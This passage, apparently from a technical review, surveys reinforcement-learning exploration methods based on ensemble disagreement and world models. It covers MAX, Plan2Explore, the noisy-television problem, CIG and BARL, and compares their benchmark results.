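Shyam and colleagues also tested MAX on two simulated robots with continuous movements. One was a four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze. For these tests, MAX used 32 networks and retrained both the networks and the policy from scratch every 25 steps. It reached the far end of the maze in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps. By then the reactive agents had got about halfway.

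The researchers measured how useful the half-cheetah data were for learning to run and flip, skills the explorer had received no reward for. After every 2,000 steps of exploration, they trained an ensemble on the data collected so far, trained policies for both skills inside the ensemble, and tested those policies on the simulated robot.

To find out what made the difference, they compared MAX with three variants:

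| Method | Score | Trains its policy inside the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | Divergence between next-state predictions | Yes |
| TVAX | Variance across simulated trajectories | Yes |
| JDRX | Divergence between next-state predictions | No |
| PERX | Prediction error | No |

Both active methods did better than both reactive ones, in the maze and on the cheetah. MAX and JDRX use the same score and learning algorithm, but JDRX learned its policy only from transitions it had already collected, so its slower progress is good evidence that planning helps. On the cheetah, planning mattered mainly for flipping, since random data were already enough for running.

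MAX and TVAX use different scores. Once every network has learned that the ball rolls left or right with equal probability, half of the simulated balls end up at −1 and half at +1, so the variance across trajectories is 1. Because of this variance, TVAX would still treat the roll as worth exploring, however many rolls it had already observed. MAX gives the roll a score of zero because the networks' predictions are identical.

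Shyam and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to the states of both robots, and MAX did noticeably better than TVAX. They attribute the difference to TVAX's inability to separate noise from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. But the two methods also sample their simulated trajectories differently, so the score may not explain all of the difference. PERX did poorly, which they also attribute to the noise.

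None of the methods, including MAX, collected data from which the ant could learn to carry out tasks in the maze by planning, even when coverage was good. Larger networks and longer training didn't help. Shyam and colleagues blame errors that build up over long simulated trajectories, so they reported only how much of the maze each agent visited.

An agent can also benefit from the structure of the disagreement score without planning far ahead. Pathak and colleagues tested a version of their method that adjusts the policy along the gradient of disagreement. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned faster when it combined this gradient with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also simulated an arm above a table holding a single object, with about 1.6 million possible actions, each a combination of a position, an angle and a choice between pushing and grasping. With the gradient, the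 arm learned to touch the object about ten times faster than with REINFORCE, a standard method that treats the reward as a black box. Each action was a complete push or grasp, so this test gives little evidence about tasks that need a long sequence of steps.

### The noisy television

PERX rewards surprise, so its agent concentrates on whatever is unpredictable, a weakness of such rewards that Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991. Researchers now call this the noisy-television problem, because such an agent could watch static on a screen forever. One early remedy was to measure errors only in features that the agent can influence, which excludes a television it cannot control. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) recount in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* that this remedy fails if the agent has the remote control, because its own actions then produce the noise.

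They borrow a standard formula from statistics to explain what a curious agent should look for:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

The variance is how much the prediction would change if the model had trained on a different sample of data, and the bias is the systematic error that would remain after averaging the predictions over many such samples. An explorer should collect data where the variance is high, because more data can reduce it. An agent that measures its prediction error observes only the combined effect of variance, bias and noise. Disagreement between the networks estimates only the variance, so it excludes the noise but also misses any bias the networks share.

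Tossing a fair coin shows how more data can reduce an ensemble's disagreement without reducing the prediction error caused by noise. With heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. If each member of the ensemble predicts the average of its own random resample of $n$ past tosses, the variance among the predictions is about $0.25/n$, which is 0.05 after five tosses and 0.0025 after 100.

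Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, a good intrinsic reward should be equally low for both. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both.

In the next test, an agent had to find a fixed goal in a three-dimensional maze. It received an intrinsic reward along the way and a reward of 1 at the goal. Agents that used disagreement performed about as well as agents that used prediction error. Another version added a television on the wall, and the agent could press a button to show a random image on it. In that version, the agents that used disagreement did better.

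The researchers also tested agents on Atari games with "sticky" actions, where the game executes either the agent's chosen action or its previous one, with equal probability. They trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone and used the game score only to evaluate them. Disagreement outperformed the earlier methods based on prediction error, although it started slightly more slowly in Pong. On the ordinary games, which are nearly deterministic, it usually matched or slightly outperformed the leading methods.

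Dropout produces varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it, which takes less computation than training five networks. On the sticky games it did worse than the ensemble, which suggests that it estimates uncertainty less well. Using the variance of the ensemble members' prediction errors also did much worse than using the variance of their predictions, even on the ordinary games. If the true value is 0 and two networks predict −1 and 1, their errors are the same size and so have no variance, even though the predictions disagree. An agent that used only the variance of the errors would therefore stop exploring too soon.

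### How much data it takes to recognise noise

As the coin example also shows, the main limit of this solution is that disagreement about a random event disappears only after many observations. Until then, it can be mistaken for ignorance worth resolving.

Shyam and colleagues saw this when they turned the leftmost state of the chain into a trap. Whatever the agent did there, it was equally likely to stay or to move one step right. The three networks fitted these random outcomes differently, so they disagreed about a state next to the start. This disagreement masked the weaker signal from the unexplored states on the right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly, and the researchers acknowledge that it struggled with the trap.

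Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain from a further observation does go to zero as data accumulate, under fairly mild conditions. Their proof says nothing about a fixed amount of data unless one also assumes how smooth the dynamics are. For a GP with a Matérn kernel, the rate they give is

$$n^{-1/(2+D/\alpha)},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $D$ the number of inputs and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the true function. With $\alpha=2.5$ and the pendulum's three inputs, halving this quantity takes about nine times as much data. With the cheetah's 24 inputs, it takes about 3,100 times as much. The rate applies to data from random or passive sampling, and active sampling may improve on it.

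Uneven noise also biases exploration based on disagreement, because the disagreement that remains after $n$ visits to a place is roughly $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance there. Suppose two places have noise variances of 1 and 0.01. An agent that always goes where disagreement is highest will visit the noisier place about 100 times as often, and will continue to do so long after it has learned the average outcome at both. The information gain doesn't have this bias, because it depends on the ratio of disagreement to noise, which is about $1/n$ at both places. To compute it, however, the agent needs a good estimate of the noise at each place, which it also has to learn from data.

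Some researchers have looked for ways to recognise noise sooner. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent uses one network to predict both the next state and the noise variance. Its reward is the squared prediction error minus the predicted noise variance. In small grid worlds, it explored about as well as an agent rewarded for prediction error alone. When the researchers added a television that the agents could control, only the agent whose reward subtracted the noise variance explored much of the world.

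In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) return to Schmidhuber's proposal of rewarding improvement in the model. They argue that most methods need too much data to distinguish noise from ignorance, so noise dominates early exploration. In their method, a second network predicts the dynamics model's error before its last update. The reward is that predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Where the outcome is pure noise, the error soon stops improving and the reward falls to about zero. When Hou and colleagues repeated the handwritten-digit test, random and predictable transitions earned similar rewards from the start, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 steps. Computing this reward requires observing the outcome, so the agent can't use it to score imagined plans.

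They compared several rewards on the car in the valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers in place of its position and speed. The researchers divided the car's possible states into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited, averaging over five runs:

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
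|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Error in features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |

Disagreement had the highest coverage without noise, but adding noise cut its coverage by a third. Some loss is unavoidable in this test, since an agent that set the extra control at random would be frozen half the time. Learning progress had the highest coverage in the noisy version, but its lead of six percentage points was much smaller than the 14.6-point variation between its runs. Subtracting the predicted noise did badly in both versions, although it had worked well in the grid worlds.

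This kind of noise may be especially problematic for an ensemble because the random numbers also become input to its next prediction. The networks may never have been trained on anything like that input, so they can disagree about it even if they have learned to model the noise itself as unpredictable.

Joseph and colleagues ran a broader test with distractors that the agent's actions could trigger. On three grid-world tasks, agents with rewards based on prediction error or the novelty of states almost never succeeded once the distractors were added. Even an agent that multiplied disagreement by a novelty bonus failed. Only plain disagreement and their own reward, which also uses an ensemble, kept working. One of the methods that failed had sought a wide spread of states and, on one of the tasks without noise, completed about twice as many episodes as any other method. A reward that works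 very well in a simulator without noise can therefore fail once the observations contain noise.

They describe ensemble methods as immune to such distractors by construction, but in the ant maze, plain disagreement covered less of the maze with noise than without it, although it still did better than the novelty and error rewards. Their own reward kept nearly all of its coverage. The noise had less effect on a button puzzle, where the combination of disagreement and novelty did better with noise than without it. The researchers could not explain this improvement.

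### Maximising total uncertainty

An agent doesn't need to separate noise from ignorance if its environment contains almost no noise. *Learning Awareness Models* (Amos, Dinh et al., 2018) relied on this in experiments with a simulated robot hand. The hand had 13 motors and 132 sensor readings, including joint angles and pressures. In each episode, a box, cylinder or ellipsoid of random size lay beneath the hand. The agent could detect the object only through its effect on the hand.

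The dynamics model was a single network that predicted a probability distribution for every sensor. The planner used MPC to maximise the total entropy of these predictions over the next 100 steps. Noise normally adds to total entropy, but the simulation was deterministic apart from the unseen object. Any uncertainty therefore came from a poor model or from not yet having felt the object properly, and touching the object could reduce both.

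With this objective, the hand played with the object. When the researchers told the planner to minimise entropy instead, the hand pulled away, so the model had learned that contact made its sensory input harder to predict. They then tested models by planning for the greatest pressure on the fingertips, which usually requires squeezing the object. They report that models trained on the uncertainty-seeking data gave better control. When the hand was not touching the object, such a model also identified the object's shape better than one trained on a fixed grasping routine.

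Amos and colleagues had to add random disturbances, each similar to the one before, to the planner's actions. Without them, the planned episodes were too alike and the models were worse. The quality of the data therefore depended on both planning and random movement.

The same objective would be a poor choice for a robot with uneven noise. In a one-dimensional regression by Caron and colleagues, the noise was largest in the middle of the range, where data were plentiful. Total entropy peaked there, even though the model had little left to learn in that region. The information gain from an ensemble stayed low in the middle and rose where data were missing. When the noise was the same everywhere, both scores were high in similar regions. A planner that maximises total entropy can therefore be adequate in a simulator with uniform noise but steer data collection towards noise on a machine with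 one unreliable sensor.

### Chaotic systems and longer plans

Some systems are hard to predict without being random. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but where each will land is so hard to predict that an agent rewarded for prediction errors might never stop playing with them. Rewarding disagreement solves this only if the networks eventually converge on the same prediction. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022), which also uses disagreement as a reward, adds the condition that the networks have enough capacity. Networks that are too small might converge on different approximations and continue to disagree. They might also converge on the same wrong one, and the agent would then stop exploring the keys while its model of them was still poor.

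Chaotic dynamics make matters worse because small differences grow with each simulated step. If a difference doubles at every step, two predictions that start 0.001 apart are about 1 apart after ten steps. A score like TVAX's, which measures the spread of whole trajectories, would then be large even though the networks almost agree on each step. MAX's score avoids this because it compares predictions that start from the same state. But its planner still has to simulate those ten steps to decide where to go, and the agent may end up somewhere other than where the planner predicted.

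Predicting further ahead also brings in more noise. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) studies agents that predict quantities accumulated over many future steps. Chance events, including the agent's own random choices, make these quantities uncertain even for a perfect predictor. The exploration reward is therefore the prediction error multiplied by the variance among an ensemble's predictions, so it disappears once the members agree, even if the error remains.

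An agent may still need long plans to reach informative states. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* tests this on a noisy system that behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Without control, the ball can stay in one valley for a long time and produce many nearly identical measurements. The agent has a single control, which pushes on only one of the two state variables, so crossing to the other valley takes sustained effort. The agent collected 250 measurements and replanned after each one. It scored each plan by how much information the plan would provide about the dynamics throughout a chosen region of states and actions.

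Longer plans took the ball across the ridge more readily, which helps explain why they generally left less uncertainty in this study. The model's true error followed the same trend, which is stronger evidence of learning than a fall in uncertainty alone. However, the conditions were favourable because the noise was Gaussian, equally strong everywhere and of known size, and the state had only two dimensions.

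The agent did substantially better than white noise, an input that changes independently at every step. Pink noise came closest to the agent's performance. It fluctuates slowly enough to push the ball in one direction for a while and carry it over the ridge, and it requires no model and almost no computation. The random disturbances that helped the simulated hand were similarly persistent. Comparing planned exploration with independent random actions can therefore overstate its value, since a random input that varies more slowly may already reach many of the same states.

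## Simulation experiments from camera images

Most of the agents described so far read joint angles, positions and speeds directly. A robot with a camera gets images instead, which makes it much harder to turn an ensemble's variance into a useful score.

### Why pixels are a poor place to measure disagreement

When an ensemble predicts all 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 colour image, the variance of its predictions depends on how much of the picture changes, which has little to do with how much there is to learn. That variance is therefore a poor guide to which images the agent should seek out.

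Suppose two models disagree about where a white ball will stop on a black floor. The ball covers 16 pixels, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the two predicted positions don't overlap, the models differ in 32 pixels, and the variance summed over the three colour channels is 24, whether the positions are 5 pixels apart or 50. If the models also disagree by 0.15 about the brightness of a wall that fills half the picture, that adds about 35. A planner that maximises pixel variance would therefore choose to view the wall rather than test where the ball stops.

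A single image doesn't show how fast the ball is rolling, so the model needs a memory of earlier images. Predicting every pixel at every simulated step also takes a lot of computation. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical to model the dynamics directly in images.

World models predict in a compact representation instead. In the type that most of these studies use, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), an encoder compresses each image into a list of features. A recurrent network combines these features with a memory of earlier images and actions to form a latent state $s_t$, which stands in for the true state. The model learns two ways of arriving at $s_t$. One, written $q$, uses the new image $o_t$. The other, $p$, has to predict $s_t$ from the previous latent state and action alone. Leaving rewards aside, training maximises

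$$\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t\mid s_t)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\big\|\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

The first term is high if a decoder can reconstruct the image from the latent state. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowers the total if the latent state contains information the model could not have predicted without the image. After training, the model can simulate with $p$ alone, without generating images, so an agent can simulate thousands of trajectories in parallel.

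### How Plan2Explore works

Many later agents that explore from images build on Plan2Explore, the agent that Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, or are compared with it. Plan2Explore has only one world model, so there are no other world models to compare its predictions with. Sekar and colleagues therefore add five small networks with two hidden layers each. Each network takes the current latent state and an action, and predicts the features of the next image, a list of 1,024 numbers. The variance of the five predictions is the intrinsic reward.

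They also tried having the networks predict three versions of the next latent state. Predicting the image features worked better, possibly because the longer output gives the networks more parameters.

In each round of data collection, the agent retrains the world model and the five small networks. It then uses the world model to generate imagined trajectories from latent states in its stored experience, and trains an exploration policy on them with the small networks' disagreement as the reward. It does this with Dreamer, an algorithm that normally trains a policy on a task reward inside a world model. One network chooses the actions, and a second estimates the reward beyond the end of the imagined trajectory.

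When exploration ends, the agent is given a reward function. For running backwards, the reward is the simulated cheetah's backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. The agent uses this function to label its stored experience and trains another small network to predict the reward from the latent state. It then trains a new policy in imagination, with the predicted reward in place of disagreement. Sekar and colleagues call this zero-shot because the agent collects no further data. In the few-shot version, the agent also practises the task for a limited number of episodes and adds these episodes to its data.

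The reward predictor learns only from data collected during exploration. If the cheetah never moved backwards in that data, the predicted reward for running backwards is an extrapolation, and so are the world model's predictions of which actions produce that motion.

### Results in 2020

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that have to balance, swing, reach or run. The agents received only 64-by-64 images. Each explored for 3.5 million simulation steps, or 3,500 episodes, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds. A perfect score is about 1,000.

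The researchers compared Plan2Explore with four baselines: a curiosity agent that sought out the world model's prediction errors, an agent that acted at random, a version of MAX that they adapted to images, and an agent that used Plan2Explore's disagreement score but could not plan more than one step beyond its stored experience. All shared the same world model design. As a reference, the researchers also trained Dreamer on each task separately, with the task reward available throughout.

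They ran MAX and the one-step agent only on the eight tasks of their main comparison. Averaging their published zero-shot scores separately for those eight and the other twelve gives rather different pictures:

| Agent | Eight main tasks | Other twelve tasks | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 637 | 515 | 564 |
| Curiosity (prediction error) | 442 | 521 | 489 |
| Random actions | 218 | 425 | 342 |
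| Disagreement, one step ahead | 227 | – | – |
| MAX, adapted to images | 172 | – | – |
| Dreamer, with task reward | 702 | 690 | 695 |

On the eight main tasks, Plan2Explore reached 91% of Dreamer's score, which fits the paper's conclusion that the method almost matches an agent that receives rewards. On the other twelve, it reached 75%, and curiosity did slightly better. Across all 20 tasks, Plan2Explore was the best of the agents without rewards on ten, curiosity on six and random actions on four. On a task where a finger has to turn an object to a target, the random data led to a score of 464, compared with 271 for Plan2Explore and 436 for Dreamer.

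Plan2Explore scored 793 on swinging the pendulum up, compared with 57 for curiosity, and this task accounts for half of its overall lead over curiosity. With only three seeds, small differences on other tasks are weak evidence that one method is better.

Planning ahead clearly mattered. The one-step agent used the same measure of disagreement as Plan2Explore but averaged 227 on the main tasks, little more than random actions did. On the cheetah running task, it scored 9, compared with 784 for Plan2Explore.

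In the few-shot test, the agents explored for 1 million steps and then practised each of the eight tasks for 150,000 steps. Plan2Explore averaged 644 and the curiosity agent averaged 538. Dreamer averaged 700 after practising each task for 1.15 million steps, so Plan2Explore came within 8% of its score with about an eighth as much practice on each task. On the hopping task, Plan2Explore scored 307 and Dreamer scored 163.

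Sekar and colleagues also tested whether data collected for one task would work for others. They let Dreamer collect data while it learned to make the simulated cheetah run forwards, then used its model to train policies for running backwards and for flipping in both directions. These policies did about as well as ones based on random data. Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks.

### Newer benchmarks and a weakness of world models

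These were the best results for reward-free exploration from images in 2020. World models have since improved, and harder tests have replaced the Control Suite. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in DreamerV3, a successor to Dreamer. On 25 Control Suite tasks, many of the explorers needed only 1 million steps to match an agent trained on the task, although they read joint sensors instead of images in this test. Craftax, a game like a simple Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools, was much harder. After 5 million steps of exploring it from images, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task.

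Later work also found a weakness in how these agents predict future states. Berger and colleagues trained RSSMs on four Control Suite tasks, with five runs per task, and gave each model an ensemble of five one-step predictors. They then used the models to predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. To check the predictions, they had the models output body positions as well as images, and ran the same actions in the simulator.

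From familiar states, the predicted positions drifted from the true ones while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error remained. By contrast, when ensembles predict joint readings, their predictions usually become unstable in unfamiliar regions and their uncertainty rises with the error.

Berger and colleagues suggest this happens because imagined trajectories drift towards regions with plenty of training data, whatever the real system would do. They acknowledge that their evidence for this drift is qualitative. If they are right, an explorer that imagines going through an unfamiliar door may imagine itself back in a familiar room a few steps later, and give the trip too low a score. The five networks could each be working correctly, because they measure disagreement about the next step from wherever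 the imagined trajectory is. Some researchers also use latent disagreement to keep agents out of danger, where a falsely low reading is more serious.

The problem may affect exploring agents less than this experiment suggests. The models had trained on data from a policy that pursued a task, whereas an explorer keeps adding unfamiliar data. The explorers in Joseph and colleagues' and Keller and colleagues' work also imagine only 15 steps at a time. But the later task policy also trains in imagination, and Berger and colleagues found that the models consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. They suspect that the latent dynamics cause this overestimate and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not remove it.

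### Taking account of the rest of the trajectory

Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately, which leads to the double counting described earlier. Some other agents avoid repetition within a trajectory but don't account for what they have already learned, so they give a familiar room the same score as an unfamiliar one if neither has appeared in the trajectory so far.

To remove the double counting, Joseph and colleagues derived a reward called conditional information gain (CIG), which accounts for both past experience and the earlier steps of the imagined trajectory. The agent estimates the noise term from the ensemble's errors on its training data, so nobody has to tune it. Computing the reward for 15 steps takes very little time compared with running the networks.

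Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other rewards, including Plan2Explore's. Every agent received 64-by-64-pixel images and used the same DreamerV2 world model. Five of the twelve tasks included distractors.

CIG had the highest average score across the twelve tasks, after scaling each task by its best result. Its estimated chance of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task was above 79%. Apart from the grid world and the ant maze already described, its widest lead was on a table with three cubes, where many consecutive steps only move the arm. On a task that required fetching a key to open a locked door, CIG's results overlapped with those of Plan2Explore by the end.

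Joseph and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in the ant maze. Without the correction for earlier steps, the agent learned steadily but more slowly. Removing the noise term as well made no clear difference.

These scores measure the share of maze cells or cube arrangements the agent visited, or how often it happened to complete a task. Joseph and colleagues did not train policies for later tasks, so their results don't show that CIG's data produce a more useful model.

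### Disagreement against other intrinsic rewards

To measure usefulness, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and its data after exploration, discarded the policy, and trained a new one on a task. They compared its score with that of an agent trained on the task from scratch for the same number of steps. They defined gain as the difference between the two scores, expressed as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score.

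They averaged it over nine settings, pairing each of three environments with three kinds of world model. The environments were a simulated walker with joint sensors, the same walker with images, and Craftax with images. One kind of model reconstructs the image, as the RSSM above does, and the other two learn their features without reconstructing anything.

| Intrinsic reward | What the agent seeks | Mean gain |
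|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | States far from earlier ones in a learned feature space | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | States new both to the agent and to the current episode | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | States where it cannot predict the output of a fixed random network | 20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | High variance among predictions | 19.8% |
| MAX | High divergence among predictions | 18.0% |
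| Prediction error | Surprising next states | 17.7% |
| CIG | Disagreement not covered by earlier steps | 10.7% |

Disagreement did well, but three rewards that don't use an ensemble did at least as well. The gaps between the middle rows are too small to rank those rewards. CIG's gain was about half that of plain disagreement, although Joseph and colleagues found that CIG had better coverage. The studies used different tasks and world models, and Keller and colleagues warn that they can't blame complexity alone because features and settings also differed. Still, the simplest reading is that reaching more places does not guarantee a better model for later tasks.

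The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of reward. Proto-RL and a simpler agent both look for states far from earlier ones, but the simpler agent measures distance in a different feature space. The simpler agent's exploration was slightly worse than no exploration, with a mean gain of −1.7%.

On Craftax, Never Give Up did best. After 500,000 steps of practice, its agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up's memory of the current episode complements the world model's memory, which handles long chains of crafting steps poorly. When they trained policies for Craftax with no practice, a simple prediction-error reward was among the best.

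They also found that a better zero-shot score doesn't always mean better learning afterwards. On Craftax, training the task policy for 50,000 updates in imagination instead of 5,000 improved its zero-shot score but made it worse at learning from practice later. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score stopped rising and later learning got even worse. For the walker with images, more training in imagination improved both. The Craftax policy may be committing to the parts of the game that the model predicts well.

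Coverage was incomplete in a simulated kitchen. The agents explored for 1 million steps with a robot arm and were then tested on six tasks, such as moving a kettle and flipping a light switch. None of the 24 intrinsic rewards led to a policy that could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner, at 20%.

### Adding structure or human preferences

A robot arm above a cluttered desk can learn a lot about its own movements without touching anything. It could also hit the desk at many different speeds, and a reward for disagreement would encourage each unfamiliar impact, even though later tasks are more likely to involve the drawer or the blocks.

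One remedy is to use a model that represents each object separately. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* does this with a method called CEE-US, which uses an ensemble of graph neural networks to compute how the objects affect one another. The planner looks several steps ahead for disagreement among the networks, and finds interactions between objects more efficiently than with models that lack this structure. After exploration, the same planner can manipulate objects with no further training. With ordinary networks, it also completed some of the tasks, but less often.

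CEE-US needs the objects' positions as input. The paper suggests that software for finding objects in images could supply them, but does not test this.

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) keeps the image-based world model but changes the reward. It first collects images with Plan2Explore, then shows GPT-4 pairs of these images and asks which is more interesting. A network learns from these choices to score images. During exploration, the world model also learns to predict this score, so the agent can score imagined states without querying GPT-4 again.

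The exploration reward is the predicted interest plus the ensemble's disagreement multiplied by a weight. The weight is small when predicted interest is below a threshold and larger above it. In a dungeon game, the agent first heads for a key, which has high predicted interest, and then puts more weight on actions whose results it can't predict, such as picking the key up.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in two dungeon tasks and on a simulated desk with buttons, blocks, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. The score peaked at moments such as opening the drawer. They report richer interaction with objects during exploration and fast learning of later tasks. The method gives up some generality because it needs a description of the environment and an initial round of Plan2Explore, which took 1 million steps on the desk. GPT-4's preferences also steer the agent away from anything that looks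 dull in a picture, such as an unusually slippery patch of desk, even if the world model predicts it badly.

### Variance as a guide to a hidden goal

Some recent agents use predictive variance while pursuing a goal. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, consider a robot that has to drive to a fridge it can't yet see. A world model that makes a single prediction tends to place the fridge where it stood in the training data. Theirs starts from random noise and produces a different plausible future for each sample. The planner compares these futures $\hat z_i$ with the features $z_g$ of an image of the goal, and minimises

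$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\hat z_i-z_g\|^2-\beta\,U,$$

where $U$ is the variance among the $N$ futures and $\beta$ sets the weight of exploration. The robot is therefore willing to turn towards parts of the kitchen where the model can't tell what it will see.

This differs from maximum-variance exploration in two ways. The model trains once on a fixed set of recordings and does not learn from what the robot finds. The variance comes from one model's samples, so it includes ordinary randomness as well as anything hidden from view. The planner could therefore steer the robot toward a flickering screen, just as a curious agent is drawn to the noisy television.

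In single runs in a large simulated maze, removing the exploration term lowered the success rate from 83.5% to 76.5% with one version of the predictor and from 85.5% to 79.5% with another. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of sampled futures, the term raised the success rate by as much as 7 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 1, so the size of its effect in the maze is uncertain.

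The kitchen results show more clearly that the exploration term helps when the goal is mostly out of view. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the robot reached it in one of six attempts without the term and five of six with it. When the fridge was fully or almost fully visible, adding the term reduced successes from 21 of 22 attempts to 19. There were few attempts, but the pattern makes sense because a robot that can already see its goal gains nothing by looking elsewhere.

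### Replacing the ensemble with predicted returns

Tran and Yu (2026) drop the ensemble in *Second Thoughts*. Their agent has a task reward from the start, and they argue that it needs to determine whether its choice of action matters for the task. Even in a state whose dynamics the model predicts well, one action may lead to success and another to failure.

Before its first success, the agent imagines five short action sequences from the same latent state and predicts the total reward of each. It also repeats its current policy's own sequence three times, to see how much the prediction varies by chance. The exploration bonus is

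$$b=\frac{\text{standard deviation across the five sequences}}{\text{standard deviation across the repeats}}.$$

If the five sequences have predicted rewards of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, their standard deviation is about 3. The bonus is then about 6 if the repeats vary by 0.5, but only 0.6 if they vary by 5, because chance could then explain most of the spread. The agent rescales and caps the bonus, and phases it out after the first success. It follows a planner instead of its policy only if the planned sequence beats the policy's own by more than twice the standard deviation of the repeats.

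On ten robot-arm tasks with image inputs and rewards only for success, this agent succeeded in 84% of test episodes, compared with 60% for the agent it builds on and 5% for Plan2Explore. On three tasks with a simulated hand, the success rates were 76%, 40% and 32%, respectively. But Plan2Explore tied for the best result on opening a door with the hand and had the highest score on catching a ball in a cup.

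The experiments measured how well each agent learned one task at a time, so Plan2Explore's low scores don't show that it builds a poor general model. They also don't show that the new bonus is a better guide to exploration. On the three tasks that needed the most precision, the full method succeeded in 53% of episodes and the original agent in 8%. Adding a permanent version of the bonus without the planner gave 6%. With the planner but without the test for accepting its plans, success was 32%, so most of the improvement came from planning and from choosing when to accept the plans.

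## Controlled comparisons with exploration aimed at a particular task

An agent with a known task doesn't need to learn all of the dynamics. A robot arm that has to pick up a cup needs good predictions for slow movements near the cup, but not for swinging its elbow at full speed. An agent that maximises variance will still try the fast swings if its predictions for them are less certain.

A model can be accurate on average but useless for the task. Suppose a good policy visits only 2% of the state space, and one model has an error of 1 everywhere while another has an error of 5 in that 2% and 0.5 everywhere else. The second model has the lower average error (0.59), but its predictions are five times worse in the states a good policy visits. In *Ready Policy One*, Ball, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020) also object that exploring by disagreement may take the policy to regions that have nothing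 to do with the task, which may be unsafe on a real robot.

### How BARL chooses a query

In 2021 Mehta and colleagues tested the objection with BARL (Bayesian active reinforcement learning), an algorithm that can query a simulator at any state and action. It has the reward function from the start and must learn the dynamics. After one random query, it repeats these steps:

1. Fit a GP to the transitions observed so far.
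2. Draw 15 plausible versions of the dynamics from the GP.
3. For each version, plan the trajectory that would earn the most reward if that version were true.
4. Score 1,000 candidate pairs of state and action by how much each would reveal about the best trajectory.
5. Query the simulator at the candidate with the highest score.

As with information about the dynamics, BARL can compute this score without imagining each outcome, because an outcome reveals as much about the best trajectory as the best trajectory reveals about the outcome. The score is

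$$H[s'\mid s,a,D]-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}H[s'\mid s,a,D,\tau_j^*],$$

where $D$ is the data so far, $\tau_j^*$ is the best trajectory under the $j$-th version of the dynamics, and $n$ is 15. For the second term, BARL adds each $\tau_j^*$ to the data as if it had really observed it, and recalculates the uncertainty at the candidate.

Suppose the state is a single number and the noise variance is 0.1. Candidate A lies on the way to the goal and has a variance of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 when BARL adds any of the 15 trajectories. Candidate B lies in a distant corner and has a variance of 1, which stays at 1 because no trajectory goes near it. A scores $\tfrac12\ln(0.9/0.3)\approx0.55$ nats and B scores zero, so BARL queries A, whereas a learner that maximises variance queries B.

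The first term of the score, on its own, is the maximum-uncertainty rule. Mehta and colleagues used it as a baseline, with the same GP, to see what the second term adds.

### BARL against maximum uncertainty

They counted how many transitions each method needed before its controller did as well as one that planned with the true dynamics. On the lava path, a moving point must reach a goal through a narrow gap between two pools of lava. The plasma task is to hold the pressure in a simulated fusion reactor at a set level, and the reacher is an arm with two joints that must touch a target. The last column is for an agent that used the same kind of GP but collected its data by attempting the task. All figures are medians of five runs.

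| Task | BARL | Maximum uncertainty | Attempting the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava path | 11 | 41 | 41 |
| Pendulum | 16 | 46 | 46 |
| Cartpole | 91 | 121 | 161 |
| Plasma pressure | 96 | Not solved | 36 |
| Reacher | 251 | Not solved | 751 |

BARL needed far fewer transitions than maximum uncertainty on the first two tasks. The cartpole result is less certain, because when the researchers ran both methods again for a later paper, BARL needed 111 transitions and maximum uncertainty again needed 121. They attribute the two failures of maximum uncertainty to the reacher's larger state space and the plasma's less smooth dynamics.

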